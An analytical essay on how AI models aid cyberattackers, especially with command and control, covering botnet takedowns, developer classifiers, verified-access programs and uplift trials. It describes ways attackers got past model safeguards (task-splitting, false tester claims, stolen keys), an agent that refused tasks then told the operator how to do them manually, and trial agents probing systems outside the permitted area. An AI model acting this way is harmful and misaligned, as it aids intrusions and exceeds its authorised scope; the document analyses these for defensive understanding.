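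Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the suppliers of ransomware gangs, supports both halves of that statement. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains in November 2026. Of those servers, 102 belonged to StealC, a password-stealing service that had already lost servers to police in June. Either its operators had replaced them or the first operation had missed some. But the police also recovered stolen credentials belonging to 6.4 million people and arranged for victims to find out whether theirs were included. Once victims change their passwords, the stolen ones are useless even if the operators replace their servers.

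Some takedowns cut the link between the attacker and the infected machines. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company did this to Sality, a botnet that had operated since 2003 and still included more than 15,000 computers. The machines passed orders to one another, so there was no central server to seize. Each kept a list of other infected machines that were reachable from the internet, and checked every 40 minutes whether those machines were still online.

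On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike worked with US and European authorities to invalidate the real entries on these lists and insert the addresses of its own sinkholes, which are servers that receive calls from infected machines but give them no orders from the criminals. Authorities also seized domains from which the machines could have downloaded more malware. Building a new command server in ten minutes wouldn't help Sality's operator, because the already infected machines have no way to find it. The operator would have to infect computers again. That remains possible, since authorities announced no arrests and haven't publicly identified the operator (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

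An incomplete takedown can fail quickly. Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers, had four ways to reach its operators, including messages in a public blockchain and the titles of events in an online calendar. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*, the company and its partners disrupted all four at the same time in May 2026, because the operators could have rebuilt the botnet through any that survived. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it dealt with the blockchain, whose records nobody can delete, but says that the infected machines now contact an address CrowdStrike controls.

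### Why the implant has to go as well

A machine that can't reach its operator is still infected. CrowdStrike warns that the malware already on Sality's victims remains active and that owners should remove it. For about eight years, Sality mostly installed a program that watches for a copied cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the operator's. This program needs no orders to redirect a payment, so it can presumably keep stealing after the takedown. Sality also attaches itself to other programs and spreads through shared folders and removable drives without its operator's help.

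The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that took part in the operation, is helping to identify and alert Sality's victims. In 2023, the authorities who took down Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, went further and had the malware deleted from victims' machines, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. When prosecutors later indicted Qakbot's alleged leader, an FBI official quoted by the department said that even after that he had gone on supplying ransomware gangs by "alternative methods". Prosecutors also moved to confiscate more than $24 million in cryptocurrency, which an agent would not be able to recover by rebuilding infrastructure.

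The same reasoning applies inside a single company. If the clerk's employer only blocks the attacker's server, the implant will keep trying to connect and may eventually try an address that nobody has blocked. TrendAI therefore advises defenders to combine taking down a server with network blocking and continued monitoring for reconnection attempts. The team also has to look for other implants and change any passwords the attacker could have read. Restoring from a backup isn't always safe. Anthropic reports that the French-speaking hacktivist mentioned in the first section had tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back.

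### Attributing tools that exist only once

Investigators often connect attacks by finding the same private tool in several networks. IBM X-Force expects this to become harder with "ephemeral malware", programs that attackers use once and then have a model rewrite. If Hive0163 used a different backdoor against each victim, investigators might treat its attacks as the work of several groups. They might also mistake unrelated criminals for one group, because people who give similar instructions to the same model may receive similar code.

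Other clues to who is behind an attack are also becoming less reliable. Flores and colleagues note that AI makes it easier to copy another group's techniques from a published report. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign either. In the Glassworm case, CrowdStrike found Russian comments throughout the source code, but cautioned that an AI tool could have written them. CrowdStrike gave more weight to a pattern that stayed consistent for more than a year, which included the malware shutting down on computers in Russia and neighbouring countries.

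Free frameworks had already weakened attribution by tool, since an investigator who finds Sliver learns little about who installed it. Investigators have long relied on other evidence too, and much of it survives when the code changes. Schipor and colleagues attributed their collection to APT36 with medium confidence, mainly because it accompanied older tools the group was known to use, including a loader from earlier campaigns. Most victims were connected to the Indian government, which also fitted APT36, and one username appeared on several of the attackers' systems. Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Russia through an operator's language and the group's methods and targets, but it could also observe the group's use of Claude, which a victim can't.

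Quick rebuilding affects clean-up as well as attribution. Responders who recognise NodeSnake know from earlier cases that Hive0163 tends to install InterlockRAT next, so they can look for it. If they find only an unfamiliar script, they have to work out from their own records what else the intruder left behind.

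## What AI developers can detect and refuse

While a victim's security team sees the files and connections an attacker leaves behind, the company that runs the attacker's AI model can see the requests that produced them, sometimes before the attack begins. The company can refuse those requests or close the attacker's account, but many requests for help with command and control look like ordinary programming or network administration.

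### Why these requests are hard to judge

Suppose somebody asks a model for a program that contacts a server every minute, collects any waiting instructions and sends back the results. The delivery company in the earlier comparison needs such a program for its vans, and the attacker needs one for the clerk's computer. Both may also want encrypted messages and a relay that keeps the server off the open internet. The important difference is whether the owners of the machines have agreed, which the code doesn't show.

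Anthropic has published the rules for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it first released in June 2026. These classifiers are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses of the model. The rules prohibit help with command and control, covert channels, attackers' servers and relays, and debugging malware, because Anthropic judges that this helps attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers also block penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems. They are not meant to block general IT, networking and cloud administration.

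The work in the Patriot Bait campaign could fall under either heading. When the operator's agent found that a relay company was splitting traffic between two servers, it solved a problem that honest administrators also have. A classifier would have little basis for blocking that exchange unless its input also included the commands going to a dental clinic's computers, which would be a very good reason to block it.

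### Splitting a project into harmless parts

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested whether models help with a harmful project when the user asks for one step at a time. "Script kiddies" are low-skilled attackers who look for easy opportunities. The researchers devised eight tasks that such a person might attempt, covering five MITRE ATT&CK tactics. They split each task into harmless-looking steps, had experts check that the steps were feasible, and tried them on ten models from four families.

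The models rarely refused a step, and most produced functionally complete code, even though they identified the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. They apparently didn't apply that ability when the request looked like routine programming. If so, a second system that only checks for misuse might catch some of what the model fails to refuse.

The researchers also ran a trial in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, either with code from a model or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. A participant with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outdoing one without it, but the interval of 46% to 72% included 50%, which would mean no difference. With only eight tasks,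 that analysis could easily miss a moderate effect.

Weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who worked both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers when they used it. Some of this gain may be chance, because if the researchers ranked people by their results without AI, those who had done unusually badly would tend to improve on their next attempt anyway.

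The study's abstract doesn't name the tasks or the five tactics, so its results are not specific evidence about command and control, though an implant and its server would be easy to divide in the same way. The models also date from mid-2025, before Anthropic introduced the classifiers on Fable.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also describes projects split across many requests as hard to detect, and defences that track those requests together as promising.

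### What each control can catch

| Control | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The conversation so far | Harmless-looking steps and false claims about who is asking |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers, using a separate system | Projects spread over many conversations |
| Review of whole sessions | Activity over hours or days | Work spread over several accounts or companies |
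| Account bans | Everything done with one account | The attacker's next account |
| Verified access | The user's identity and employer | Someone using a verified customer's stolen account |
| Sharing indicators | Traces that other companies can look for | Tools the attacker has since changed |

Training a model to refuse works best when the request itself describes the harm. Gemini refused when the Patriot Bait operator asked for a program that would infect as many machines on a network as possible. TrendAI found that when the operator couldn't get past a refusal, they moved on to another task. But the operator had already got round other safeguards, and the same agent was running the botnet. Several times the agent refused a task and then suggested how the operator could do it manually.

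Classifiers provide a check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement, and developers can choose how cautious to make them. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin stops more attackers but also more honest users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

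Some classifier failures are more serious than others. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating techniques that get round safeguards, based partly on how much they add to the tools attackers already have. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A technique that led a model to find this flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have rated as serious, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, getting a model to write a basic command server should rate low, since anyone can download Sliver. Getting an agent to run and repair the server for a beginner might deserve a higher rating.

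Reviewing whole sessions can reveal a project that no single request would. The Patriot Bait logs cover a month, and anyone reading a few days of them would have recognised a botnet. But the review may come too late to stop the attack, and it requires the company to keep its customers' conversations, which some business customers don't allow. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system intended to monitor these customers' use automatically for misuse without storing their conversations.

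Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who falsely claimed to be an authorised tester and used Claude Code to steal data and extort money, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations within a month. Claude also produced disguised versions of the tunnelling tool Chisel and wrote a new proxy program. After the damage was done, Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this type of activity and shared technical indicators with partners. The indicators were probably more useful than the bans to an organisation with an intruder still in its network, because a ban doesn't close a tunnel that is already running.

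### No known cyberattacks using Fable or Mythos

Fable has a less restricted counterpart, Mythos, which Anthropic offers to vetted users. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on either model. The attackers it describes used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic notes that safeguards greatly reduce the newer models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, but there are several other possible explanations for why it found no such activity on Fable or Mythos.

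Fable was available for about 65 of the 274 days this report covers, from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic released it on 9 June, and it shut down on 12 June, according to The Next Web. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that it returned on 1 July. A technique for getting round its safeguards had prompted US export controls, and Anthropic says a new classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

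Few attackers could have used Mythos, because Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations. Attackers may not have needed either model, since older ones were good enough for the intrusions in the report. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects, and an attacker who got past the classifiers unnoticed would probably have escaped its investigators too.

A count of attackers the classifiers stopped would be stronger evidence, as would tests in which outsiders tried to get help with command and control. The report does have some evidence that restricting access works. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all failed.

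### Stolen and resold access

Account controls depend on the person using an account being its owner. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's report worked for a month using only stolen API keys, and the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says these keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

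A stolen API key gives an attacker computing power at someone else's expense and makes the activity look like it comes from an honest company. If the AI company cancels the key, it also interrupts the honest company's work, and the attacker may have other keys. Criminals sell keys through brokers to unauthorised resellers, who replace each key as it runs out. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole those customers' real Claude credentials to sell to other resellers.

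Verified access makes some accounts more valuable to thieves, because a security company's key may unlock help that Fable otherwise refuses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) therefore requires members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in its lowest tier. Under the seven-day rule, the criminals who used a stolen key for three weeks would have lost access within seven days unless they also stole its replacement.

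### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls covers a model running on the attacker's own computer, because no company can review sessions or close an account, and the attacker can choose a version without refusals. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that guardrails won't work in the long term because people will share models without refusals the way they share hacking tools. It also says that smaller open models, especially when used in groups, are already as good as the leading companies' models.

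That comparison overstates the ability of open models, the best of which are still some months behind the best closed ones. But an attacker doesn't need the best model to set up a server or read a log. The models used in the Patriot Bait and Mexican government cases date from early 2026 or before, so open models have probably reached a similar level or soon will.

Controls on commercial services still hinder attackers who switch to running their own models. A large model needs expensive hardware, and an attacker who rents it again depends on a provider who can cut off the service. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* counts speed and supporting tools as sources of uplift even when both sides have the same model. If an attacker's own model takes ten minutes for a step that a commercial service finishes in one, the attacker can still repair a server but would struggle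 to run intrusions against dozens of organisations at once.

### Who gets the less restricted models

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Many honest users therefore still get an answer, but an attacker may also still get help from the older model, so Opus 4.8's own safeguards matter.

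Organisations can apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest.

| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and the development of offensive tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer |
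| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; the US government helps review applications |

Building a command-and-control system for an exercise presumably requires Red Team Access, which covers imitating real attackers. Every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

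Anthropic at first limited access to models this capable. When it expanded Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Soon afterwards, it released Fable with classifiers. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed laws that would require developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks and have them tested and audited (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

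OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to the security website AppSec Santa (2026), in April 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders. Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that both companies now give some models to selected partners first and have slowed some releases. Google also relies on refusals, as Gemini's response in Patriot Bait shows, and it investigates misuse, as its account of APT41's work with Gemini shows.

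### What refusals cost defenders

Defenders also need command-and-control software, for red-team exercises and for research such as Parssegny and colleagues' work on detecting Cobalt Strike. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cyber work for safety reasons.

Even a fairly accurate classifier may well block mostly legitimate requests, because attackers probably send only a small share of all requests. Most beaconing alerts are false for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose users make a million requests about cybersecurity, and 1,000 come from attackers. A classifier that blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 2% of everyone else's would stop 950 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones.

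Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are equally robust. If both statements are right, most of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks were unnecessary.

Verification reduces the problem but takes time. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But a company that has just found an intruder can't wait two weeks for Red Team Access. Defense Access is quicker and covers most of what the company would need. If the company hires outside consultants, as a small clinic probably would, they need separate approval to use the program for clients. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still be blocked from work their tier allows.

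The requirements for Red Team Access favour established firms. A testing firm needs a recognised accreditation or similar outside proof, such as recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without that, it must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. A new firm that can't meet either set of conditions may use a downloadable model instead. No AI company could then notice if one of the firm's employees began attacking real networks.

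## How large the uplift is

Refusals, bans and vetting inconvenience defenders, which is easier to justify if AI gives attackers a large advantage. The size of that advantage depends on whether one measures time saved, harm done or new abilities. Suppose an attacker used to need four hours to set up a new server and now needs twenty minutes. They may use the time they save to attack a second company, or for something unrelated. If they do attack a second company, its security team may find the implant the same morning, so the extra attack does little harm. A beginner who could never set up a server before gains the ability to do it.

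Evidence about one of these quantities is therefore weak evidence about the others.

| Quantity | Evidence that measures it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on one task | Timed tasks with and without AI | Whether attackers use the time for more attacks |
| Tasks a person could not do before | Completion rates in trials | Whether an existing tool would have done as well |
| Attacks attempted | Banned accounts and incident counts | How many attempts would have happened anyway |
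| Harm done | Ransoms, recovery costs and stolen records | How much of any change is due to AI |

Case reports, such as those on VoidLink and Slopoly, mostly provide evidence about the first two quantities, and they lack a comparison group. Trials have one, but the main trials so far measure whole attacks or the early stages of a break-in, and none measures command and control separately.

### Chatbots in a randomised trial

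The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the American research organisation RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. They worked on three attack chains, each covering an attack from its start to its goal.

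The differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background.

An uplift of 18 percentage points would matter, but a trial with 40 people in each group is too small to show whether it is real. Suppose, as an invented example, that 12 of 40 novices finished the task without AI and 19 of 40 finished it with AI. The difference is 17.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.5 to 38.5 points. That range includes both no effect and a very large one, so a result that is "not significant" doesn't mean there was no uplift.

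Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they cover only the people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the 2.2 figure would understate how much time AI saved a typical novice.

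The gain for novices was largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it helped them with every step. Command and control comes after the break-in, so if the benefit shrinks along the chain, chatbots would have helped less with it. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems and software flaws. The study's summary doesn't describe what participants had to do in the network challenges, which are the most likely to have involved tunnels or command channels.

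Refusals also affected the result by slowing some participants with AI. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. A criminal using a downloaded model that doesn't refuse requests wouldn't have lost that time.

### The same challenges with an agent

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. People in the trial had failed the harder challenges after eight hours with a chatbot. The researchers' instructions to the agent contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process hung.

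The re-test measured what an agent can do when researchers run it on challenges they know have solutions. No novices took part and there was no group without AI, so it produced no new estimate of uplift. A novice might give up during installation, or believe the agent when it wrongly reports success. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people would find installing Claude Code daunting, but they expect that barrier to fall quickly.

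The models in the later study were also newer, and they could run commands themselves instead of advising a person who typed them. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, although the ability to run commands probably matters a great deal for command and control, where much of the work is reading errors and trying again. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

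Even so, the trial is a poor guide to what attackers can do at the end of 2026, because in the re-test a publicly available agent completed the challenges that nearly all the participants had failed. The instructions it needed were simple enough for a beginner to write. A repeat of the trial with agents would probably show a large and significant effect on completion.

### People and agents together

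A smaller trial from China, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did give people an agent. It recruited 40 participants and paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers picked partly because it seldom refuses authorised security work. The other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same practice network. Only the network's outer machines accepted outside connections, so participants had to break into one of them to reach the internal network.

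The researchers also ran the agent once by itself. They checked every reported weakness against the evidence and gave each valid one between 1 and 8 points for severity.

| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings, average | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Severity score, average | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
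| Attacked something outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

All 40 participants broke into an outer machine, so the large difference arose at the next step, the move into the internal network. Yu and colleagues don't report a significance test for this step, but an exact test for paired data gives a probability of at most about 2% that chance alone would produce so large a difference, no matter how the 16 successes were distributed among the pairs. The AI cost roughly $7.50 per person.

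This step is the closest any of the trials comes to tunnelling, because the attacker has to send traffic through the first machine to reach the others. One participant told the agent to explore the internal network from its new position, and another approved its proposal to route traffic through the gateway. But 12 of the 13 people who got inside with AI did so through the same vulnerable web application. The agent may have helped mostly by finding and exploiting that weakness, and the tunnel may have added little difficulty. Yu and colleagues don't time the tasks separately, so their results can't show whether the agent helped more with the break-in or the tunnel.

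Among participants who broke in, those with AI found weaknesses on an average of 7.77 machines, and those without it found them on 8.00. Only three people broke in without AI, and they were probably among the most skilled, so the similar averages don't show that AI is useless after the break-in.

Working alone, the agent spent its time on one web application, where it found many weaknesses but no way in. When one participant's agent stalled on the same application, the participant sent it to a more promising one, and it made progress. Another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but it found a way in after the participant told it to keep looking. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped. An attacker therefore still gained from knowing when to overrule this agent, though a stronger model might need less correction.

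The AI agents also went outside the permitted area. Participants with AI made 505 attempts on systems there, compared with 8 by participants without AI. Four people made 87% of the 505 attempts. Criminals have no permitted area, but needlessly probing extra systems gives a victim's security team more chances to notice them.

### Who gains most

In Yu and colleagues' trial, the best individual score without AI was 158, and the best with AI was 135. A much larger competition points the same way. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box, in which 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges.

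About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. Across all participants, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate, but among the top 5% the ratio fell to 1.69. The best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. AI's advantage was greatest on medium-difficulty challenges, and no AI team solved three of the hardest.

Teams entered as either human or AI teams, and Help Net Security's report doesn't mention random assignment, although it calls the results a "controlled dataset". People who already build agents may differ from other contestants in skill, equipment and determination, so the ratios describe the teams that entered and don't measure how much AI would change a given team's results.

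Among teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI were slightly slower on average, but the top AI teams were several times faster than the top human teams. AI probably let many weak teams slowly solve challenges they would otherwise have abandoned. The same effect would have reduced the speed-up in RAND's trial.

In the RAND and NeuroGrid studies, and in Che and colleagues' study of low-skilled attackers, the less skilled participants appear to have gained more than the more skilled ones, at least in what they could complete. Beginners may also gain most from help with command and control, but none of the three studies tested that directly.

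### Channels that nobody tries to cut

Researchers increasingly test models without human help. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two practice networks. One requires a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on industrial equipment. Each time the computing power a model could use while working was multiplied by the same factor, the model made about the same amount of additional progress, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore get better results by spending more on computing power. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, an American consultancy that works for the US government, reports that a leading model can now carry out the full kill chain on a real network by itself.

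These tests measure what models can do alone, not uplift. RAND's challenges also used passive systems, which don't react to an attack. Sperisen and colleagues argue that researchers now need tests with active defenders, though such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Yu and colleagues counted weaknesses and machines but didn't measure how often a security team would have noticed the intruder.

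Active defenders matter more in a trial of command and control than in trials of most other stages. Without them, an implant can check in every five seconds for a week without being cut off, and a beginner's crude script works as well as the best commercial product. The differences appear only when somebody looks for the channel and tries to cut it, so a trial without active defenders would miss most of what makes one command channel better than another, even if every participant had to build one.

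A suitable trial would begin after the break-in. Each participant would get access to one machine and free tools such as Sliver and Chisel, and half would also get a language-model agent. Defenders would then try to find and block the channel. The researchers could record how long each participant took to run a first successful command and how much of the following week the channel stayed open.

### What the risk models leave out

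Trials stop short of harm, so some researchers estimate it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine models of attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. The non-profit SaferAI led the work. Each model multiplies four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

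In one scenario, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized businesses through unpatched web software, steal data and encrypt files. The researchers estimate that, without AI, 10 such gangs would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of technical success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. The total is roughly $102 million a year.

Nine security experts then estimated how AI would change the factors in this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. These two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders those attackers, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

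The simulated experts agreed fairly well with the human experts on probabilities, but gave much lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't respond.

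The summary of the results lists three stages where AI helps most: running malicious code (MITRE's "Execution"), doing the final damage ("Impact") and breaking in ("Initial Access"). The detailed results add gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. Command and control is on neither list, but in the small-business scenario the researchers didn't ask the experts about it. To save the experts' time, they skipped any stage that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, and they estimated command and control at 90% (range 80% to 100%).

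They say this figure is high partly because small firms usually allow most outgoing traffic, and few restrict it to approved destinations. Attackers can also use encrypted web traffic, DNS tunnels or well-known cloud services, and most small firms have nobody watching for any of these.

A stage that nearly always works leaves little room for improvement. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every stage does:

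0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

If AI made one stage certain to succeed, the chance for the whole attack would rise by 1 divided by that stage's original chance.

| Stage | Chance of success without AI | Largest possible increase for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 2.0 times |
| Breaking in | 60% | 1.67 times |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 1.54 times |
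| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 1.43 times |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 1.18 times |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 1.18 times |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 1.11 times |
| Command and control | 90% | 1.11 times |

At a poorly monitored firm, a perfect command channel would thus raise the chance of success from 6.4% to about 7.1%. But if a bank's security team cut the channel in 60% of attacks, a channel it could never cut would make success up to 2.5 times as likely. Uplift in command and control could therefore be largest against the best-defended victims, although their defences are also the hardest for an AI-built tool to evade.

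The model also separates running a command channel from preparing one. Getting tools and renting servers fall under "Resource Development", which the researchers set at 100% because an attack can't begin without it. If an agent sets up a gang's servers faster, the model can show the benefit only as more gangs or more attempts. The human experts disagreed about both. Some thought automation would free a lot of time. Others replied that more attacks would attract more attention, and that joining a ransomware operation takes more than technical skill. LockBit, for example, once the largest such operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

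Murray and colleagues wrote that they saw no clear scope for language models in command and control. They published in December 2025, a month before Check Point described VoidLink and three months before the Patriot Bait operator had an agent move a botnet to a new server. Their judgement now seems to underestimate what models can do, even if models affect an attack's chance of success as little as the table suggests.

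### When one stage gets faster

Time works much like probability: speeding up one part of a job helps the whole only as much as that part's share allows. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If command and control makes up a share p of a campaign's labour and becomes s times faster, the whole campaign becomes faster by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If command and control makes up 20% of a campaign's labour and AI makes that work 10 times faster, the 20% shrinks to 2%. The other 80% is unchanged, so the campaign needs 82% of the original labour and is about 1.22 times faster (1 / 0.82). Even if command and control took no time, the campaign would be only 1.25 times faster (1 / 0.80).

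The exact speed-up therefore matters little. The Patriot Bait operator had a new server in 6 minutes and working control of the botnet in 2 hours 40 minutes. If the same job would have taken an experienced person an eight-hour day, the speed-up is 80 times by the first figure or 3 times by the second. The whole campaign speeds up by a factor of 1.25 or 1.15, respectively.

The share of labour matters more, and 20% is only an assumption. Murray and colleagues' imaginary ten-member gang provides a rough check. They assume that six members carry out attacks and four do "back-office" work such as developing tools, running infrastructure and modifying malware. If all of that back-office work counted as command and control, the share would rise to 40%, and the gang's maximum gain would be 1 / 0.60, or 1.67 times.

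Counting people gives the same limit. The researchers estimate that each attempted attack takes about five days of one person's work, so the six gang members who carry out attacks could in theory make six attempts in a five-day week. If AI did all the back-office work, the other four members could join them and the gang could make ten. Without that help, the researchers expect three attempts a week in practice rather than six, because a small gang can't manage so many attacks at once and its members have to wait for one another, which faster servers wouldn't change.

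The six attackers also spend some of their time giving orders to implants, and some of the back-office work is unrelated to command channels, so the true share could be higher or lower than 40%.

The picture changes when AI speeds up the other stages too. The table keeps the share at 20%.

| Speed-up of all other work | Whole campaign, if command and control stays the same | Whole campaign, if command and control is 10 times faster | Gain from faster command and control |
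|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 times |
| 2 times | 1.67 | 2.38 | 1.43 times |
| 5 times | 2.78 | 5.56 | 2.00 times |
| 10 times | 3.57 | 10.00 | 2.80 times |

In the last row, an attacker who still ran the infrastructure by hand would spend over 70% of the remaining time on it. Help with command and control therefore makes little difference to an attacker who does everything else by hand, but a big difference to one whose agents also search for weaknesses, read files and sort stolen data. RAND's re-test and the Mexican government breach suggest that agents can speed up those stages considerably.

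Other parts of a campaign don't get faster. The operator still has to wait for the implant's next check-in, and a victim may take weeks to decide whether to pay. As agents shorten the other steps, these delays make up more of the campaign's length, so further improvements in AI save the attacker less time.

The formula also doesn't apply to a beginner who can't set up a working channel, because they complete no campaigns and so have no original speed to multiply. An agent that sets up a server could take them from no attacks to several, unless they would otherwise have rented malware as a service.

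### Attempts and losses

If AI gives attackers more time or brings in beginners, the number of attempted attacks should rise. One of the few direct counts comes from Anthropic, which analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Verizon's annual report on data breaches included some of the results. The count shows that many people try to use Claude this way, but one person can hold several accounts, and the total leaves out attackers Anthropic never noticed. It also doesn't show how many of these people would have attacked somebody without Claude.

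Counts of attacks are even less reliable. Murray and colleagues looked for the number of serious attempts per gang but couldn't find one, because published figures often seem to count every phishing email or scan. One source puts ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million. The researchers believe roughly 3,000 people carry out such attacks, which would mean about 160,000 attempts each. With a starting figure this uncertain, even a doubling of real attacks could go unnoticed.

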